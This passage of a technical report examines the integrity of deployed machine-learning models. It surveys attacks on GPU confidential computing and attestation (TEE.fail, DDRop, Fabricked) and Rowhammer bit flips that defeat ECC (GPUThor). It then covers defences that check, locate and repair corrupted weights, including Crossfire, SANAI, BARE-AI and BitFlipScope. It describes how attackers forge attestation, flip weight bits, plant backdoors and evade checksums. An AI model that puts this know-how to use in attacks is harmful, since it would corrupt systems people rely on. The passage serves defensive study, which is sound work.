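Measurements of the slowdown mostly agree. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that it stayed below 7% for most typical language-model queries on the H100 and was close to zero for large models and long texts. NVIDIA reports that a large model loses 1.0% to 7.5% of its throughput on newer cards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss on another recent card, the B200, of about 1% to 3% with suitable settings but 30% to 40% with standard software. Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in the technology, but *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a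 fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected runs. In its tests, the larger model reached its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

The standard software was slow because sending each instruction to the card takes longer when the channel is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds per instruction. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of a language model's output, this made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one package cut the slowdown to 4%.

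Either figure is small for eye screening. If the clinic's network needed 200 instructions per photograph (an invented number), the extra delay would be 200 × 12 microseconds, or about 2.4 milliseconds. Even several times that would make no difference to a patient. The price of suitable hardware and the work of managing keys and expected measurements would matter much more to the clinic.

### Attacks on the hardware's evidence

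An attacker who obtains a processor's attestation key can sign reports about software that the processor never ran. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail*, using an attack first disclosed in October 2025. They built a device for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and placed it between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic.

The encryption on these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. By matching repeated ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then run AI workloads without protection while presenting valid NVIDIA evidence from a different computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, to the same weakness.

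*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that uses even cheaper equipment. A $159 device makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. This resembles a replay attack, and the encryption does not prevent it because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own machine with software they chose and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted machine. A clinic that checked the report would still have sent its photographs to the wrong model. The impact on AMD's system is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

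DDRop also contradicts the claim in Asad and Grunseid's background section that the hardware detects replay attacks on protected memory. Their study measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure. A clinic should not make that assumption, particularly as an update is unlikely to help. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because it does not promise that its system stops physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update.

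Other attacks need no physical access, so they are more worrying for customers who distrust their provider's software. A malicious host could use Fabricked, from researchers at ETH Zurich, to read and change the memory of machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and to forge their reports. According to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), the attack succeeded every time, and AMD has listed firmware updates. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described a related attack with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, also using only software.

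A genuine attestation report can also be misleading. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer can verify a legitimate server while connected to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected working products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

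The defence against physical attacks is largely to restrict access to the machines. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the attack device. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a processor is in a secure location, or accept only listed processors. This protection suits a clinic that trusts its provider's buildings and staff but fears a remote intruder. It offers much less to a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider controls who can enter the building.

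## Checking weights in memory while the model runs

A clinic's software may check the model's signature just before loading it, but the loaded copy can then stay in memory for weeks. If a bit in that copy later flips, neither the original check nor a new check of the file on disc will reveal it, and attestation usually won't either.

The simplest remedy is to check the copy in memory. The program hashes the weights right after loading a verified file, then hashes them again later and compares the results. It can't always reuse the publisher's hash, because software often converts or rearranges weights as it loads them. For the 100-megabyte eye-screening network, each check should take well under a second, so the clinic could run one before and after every photograph. A flipped bit normally stays flipped until something overwrites it, so two matching checks are good evidence that the weights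 were intact in between. Hashing a large language model takes far too long to repeat for every question, so researchers have looked for faster checks, some of them in the memory hardware.

### Error-correcting memory

The simplest check on stored bits is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a block even. One flip makes the number odd, which reveals the damage but not its position. A second flip makes the number even again, so the check passes. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores several check bits per block, each covering a different selection of the block's bits. When one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. Two flips produce a combination that matches no single bit, so the hardware can report the damage but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same combination as one flip somewhere else, in which case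 the hardware changes a correct bit and records a successful repair.

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code (ECC), but Lin and colleagues inferred from their GPUThor experiments that its workstation cards store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Turning on ECC had been NVIDIA's main advice since GPUHammer in 2025. It stopped every Rowhammer attack on graphics cards before GPUThor, because those attacks flipped too few bits for two flips to be likely in the same 16 bytes.

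GPUThor, published in August 2026, hammers the rows beside its target much harder. With ECC off, the researchers attacked four sections of memory on each of four card models and found about 188,600 bit flips. In 387 places two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two places three did. The RTX A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples. Based on these counts, ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker may need only one that it doesn't correct. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly describes the 387 pairs and two triples as errors that occurred with ECC on.

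The group could test ECC only on its own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not let customers turn it on. The table shows the results.

| Flipped bits in one block | What ECC does | Result on the A6000 with ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the flip | Programs kept running, and the card's count of corrected errors rose |
| 2 | Detects the damage but can't repair it | 94 cases; every program on the card stopped, and the card needed a reset |
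| 3 | Can change a fourth bit and record a repair | 1 case; nothing stopped |

The attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine would be out of service for 5.5 hours a day, because it takes about 18 minutes to recover each time. The A6000 also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error, and each section has only eight spares. Within 18 hours, one section had run out and the card reported itself as faulty.

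The group also took control of the host computer with ECC on. They needed only the one undetected error to do this, even with the IOMMU on. They could also use the detected errors, because programs on the card can keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops them, but this required the IOMMU to be off.

None of these tests with ECC on changed a model's weights; the exploits altered the tables that control access to memory. However, an intruder who controls the host can overwrite the weights directly, in memory or on disc. The Next Web warns that an undetected triple flip could leave a wrong weight unnoticed. This would take some luck on this card, because days of hammering produced only one such error, and the error would have to fall on a weight that matters. But the four sections tested are only about 1% of the card's memory, so a longer search would probably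 find more such errors.

According to OSG, NVIDIA now advises operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, use data-centre cards where they need more assurance, review who shares each card, and watch for corrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. Watching the error count takes little effort and is probably useful. With ECC off, the best GPUThor pattern produced a new flip on the A6000 about every 2.4 seconds, and ECC would count nearly all of these as corrected errors. Lin and colleagues warn that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so alerts need to trigger before then.

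The preference for data-centre cards has some support. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, A30, L4 or L40, or on several newer workstation and consumer cards. These cards may be better protected, or they may only need a different pattern. Server cards from the A100 onwards can also confine an unrepairable error to the program it affects. But their ECC is of the same strength, so a triple flip could still go undetected if an attacker managed to cause one.

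### Checksums for groups of weights

ECC treats a model like any other data, while other checks take advantage of how models store and use their weights. RADAR, a 2021 method, divides each layer's weights into groups and keeps a two- or three-bit checksum for each. According to *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025), RADAR recomputes the checksums as part of the model's normal calculation. If a checksum has changed, RADAR sets every weight in that group to zero.

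A two-bit checksum can detect one change to the lender's model and miss another. Stored as 8-bit integers, the model's weights are 68, 127 and 51, which add up to 246. Suppose, for illustration, that the program computes the checksum by dividing this sum by 128, dropping the remainder and keeping the last two binary digits, which gives 1. Flipping the sign bit of the income weight changes 68 to −60 and the sum to 118, so the checksum becomes 0 and the program detects the change. Flipping the bit worth 8 in the same weight raises the sum only to 254, so the checksum is still 1 and the program misses the change. An applicant on $2,000 a month whose margin was −0.1 before that second change would now get a loan.

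A checksum that keeps only the high-order bits of the sum catches the large changes that break models but misses many small ones. Like any simple sum, it also misses large changes that cancel out, so an attacker who knows which weights are summed together can evade it.

Setting the group to zero is a crude repair. In the lender's model, it would give every applicant a score of −4, so nobody would get a loan. Losing one group does much less harm in a network with millions of weights, but Kummer and colleagues note that zeroing only partly restores accuracy and degrades the network further when there are many flips. HASHTAG, another method from 2021, also compares hashes of the weights with stored values. Kummer and colleagues report that both methods have high detection rates on image networks but limited ability to restore the networks.

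### Hashes that locate the damage

Kummer and colleagues designed Crossfire to restore the exact original weights of graph neural networks, which analyse linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Crossfire hashes each layer, and each row and column of the layer's weights. While the model runs, it checks only the layer hashes. If one changes, it uses that layer's row and column hashes to narrow down which weights were altered.

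For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes 2,000 row and column hashes instead of a copy of a million weights. If one weight has changed, one row hash and one column hash no longer match, and the changed weight is where that row and column cross. If two weights in different rows and columns have changed, the mismatched rows and columns cross at four weights, two of which are unchanged.

Crossfire then tries three repairs. It keeps clean copies of a few weights, called honeypots, which it has rescaled so that an attacker searching for damaging flips is likely to choose them. If the damaged weight is a honeypot, Crossfire restores the copy. If the weight has a value outside the layer's normal range, Crossfire corrects the bits responsible. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero. Zero is often the right value because attackers' searches tend to choose weights close to zero, and Crossfire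 sets the smallest weights to zero before the model is deployed. It then hashes the layer again. If the hash matches the earlier one, the weights are back to their earlier state, and nobody has to test the model's accuracy.

Across 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, Crossfire was 21.8% more likely than the methods it was compared with to restore the network exactly, and predictions after repair were 10.85% better. Kummer and colleagues describe the added computing and storage as negligible even for simple networks of this kind. They assume the attacker knows the network's structure, has some training data and can flip any chosen bit, but can't reach the stored hashes or clean copies, which sit in a protected part of the processor. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might avoid the weights set to zero, but argue that doing so would make the flips less damaging.

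### Parity hidden in the weights

ECC and checksums need somewhere to store their extra bits. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores them in the model itself. The lowest bits of most weights hardly affect the output, so SANAI overwrites some of these bits with parity bits that protect the highest bits of more sensitive weights.

To find the sensitive layers, the researchers flip bits in one layer at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. In ResNet-18, protecting layers that hold about a quarter of the weights was enough to keep 95.0% accuracy when 6% of the bits were wrong. In its strongest version, SANAI computes 88 parity bits for the top four bits of each group of 12 weights (48 bits in all), which lets it correct any 12 wrong bits. An attack that flips only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, or 12 per group, so SANAI can always repair the damage. The parity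 takes up more room than the data it protects, and the tolerant layers that store it run out of space once SANAI protects about 48% of the model.

A secret key determines where the parity is stored and which weights belong to the same group. Without the key, an attacker can't deliberately concentrate flips in one group to exceed the limit of 12.

SANAI kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the undamaged model with up to 12% of bits wrong, while earlier methods of this kind tolerated only about 6%. An attack with 500 chosen flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%, and SANAI brought it back to 94.9%. Another attack lowered a Llama model's score on exam questions from 70.0% to 37.0%, and SANAI restored it fully. Rahaman and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the code. This attacker needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as on an undefended model.

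The checker tests weights each time they move from memory to the processor. In a circuit design, it detected every single-bit flip, caused no delay, and added 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its power use. It requires new hardware, so an operator can't add it to an existing graphics card.

The main results assume that flips hit only the protected layers, not the layers carrying the parity. An attacker with enough flips would have good reason to damage the parity layers too. SANAI works on weights stored as small integers, but CoarseHammer damages the few numbers that a model keeps at higher precision, so those would need separate protection. Hiding the parity changes the weights slightly, so the operator has to sign the new version, as with a compressed model.

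### Hardware that monitors the model's activity

Checks on the weights need a stored reference value. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors the numbers that pass between a network's layers instead of the weights. Counters in the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros, how spread out the values are and how far they have drifted from a stored profile of the undamaged model. A small classifier on the chip then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal.

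BARE-AI detected attacks with up to 98% accuracy on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models. It added less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time per answer, or about 6% in a faster setting. This overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more check bits to repair more flips. The tests included random, targeted and adaptive attacks.

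An accuracy of 98% may still be too low for daily use. If the classifier raised a false alarm on 1% of normal runs, a clinic that screens 100 patients a day would get about one false alarm a day. A new camera could also cause false alarms by shifting the statistics of an undamaged model. A bit flip that plants a backdoor changes little until the trigger appears, so this method would probably be worse than a hash at detecting it.

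When BARE-AI finds a damaged layer, it resets unusual weights towards that layer's normal statistics. This brought image models close to their original accuracy but only partly repaired language models.

### Range limits and second models

Abumandour and colleagues tested CoarseHammer against two defences, neither of which restored correct answers. The first, Ranger, cuts absurdly large numbers back to a normal size by limiting each layer's output to the largest value seen on a sample of the training data. It did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image and speech networks. An 8-bit network already limits its outputs, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were the same as the existing ones. The attack leaves channels stuck at those limits, which makes them as useless as an absurd value would. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the attack's success on ResNet50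 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but on the other five networks it still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs.

The second, DeepDyve, runs a smaller "shadow" model beside the main one. If the two disagree about a case, the main model processes it again. This helps with a momentary calculation error, but a flipped bit in a stored weight is still there on the second attempt. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped 20 bits in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, and rerunning them did not restore the correct answers.

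The shadow model did work as an alarm, though. Before the attack it flagged 9% of undamaged cases, so an operator watching the share of flagged cases would have seen it rise tenfold. If both models run on the same machine, an attacker can find the shadow model's vulnerable weights in the same way as the main model's. Running the shadow model on a separate machine would make it harder to attack and leave the clinic with a working, if less accurate, model.

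### Reload, repair or refuse

For a small model, the best response to a failed check is to reload the file and verify its signature again. At one gigabyte per second, the eye-screening network would load in a tenth of a second. Before reloading, the operator should save a copy of the damaged memory as evidence. Reloading does not fix weak memory cells or remove the attacker's program, so if the check fails again, the operator should move the model to another machine.

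Karamat and colleagues point out that large models are harder to reload because storage and network speed limit how fast an operator can restore them, and that the stored copy may be damaged too. Their tool, BitFlipScope, looks for the damaged part instead. If a clean copy is available, BitFlipScope runs the clean and deployed models on the same inputs and finds the first block of layers where their internal values diverge. It then hashes the weights in that block and compares only the ones whose hashes differ. For one model, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in every case tested.

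When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how much the model's errors change. The errors change much more when the block is damaged, and the tool switches that block off. The table shows scores on exam questions after an attack that flipped one bit.

| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | With the damaged block switched off |
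|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

This is impressive for a repair that uses only the damaged model, but it produces a different model with lower accuracy. A hospital that approved the model with 69% accuracy has not approved the one with 56%. Zeroing groups of weights or resetting weights towards an average has the same problem. A repair is safe to use without a new approval only if a hash confirms that it restored the original weights. Approximate repairs suit systems where a worse answer is better than none, such as a navigation aid that can't stop mid-journey.

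The remaining option is to give no verdict and pass the case to a person. ECC already forces this when it stops the card after an error it can't correct. As with failed signature checks, an attacker could use this to block verdicts, so the operator needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same machine, such as a clinician who reads the photographs.

Refusing new cases after a failed check doesn't correct verdicts already given. If the clinic checks memory once an hour and a check fails at three o'clock, any verdict since the successful check at two may be wrong. The clinic can use its decision log to find the affected photographs and run them again on a clean copy of the model, or it can hold back each verdict until the next check succeeds. An hour's delay makes no difference to most eye patients, but an insulin pump that must deliver a dose every five minutes would have to check much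 more often.
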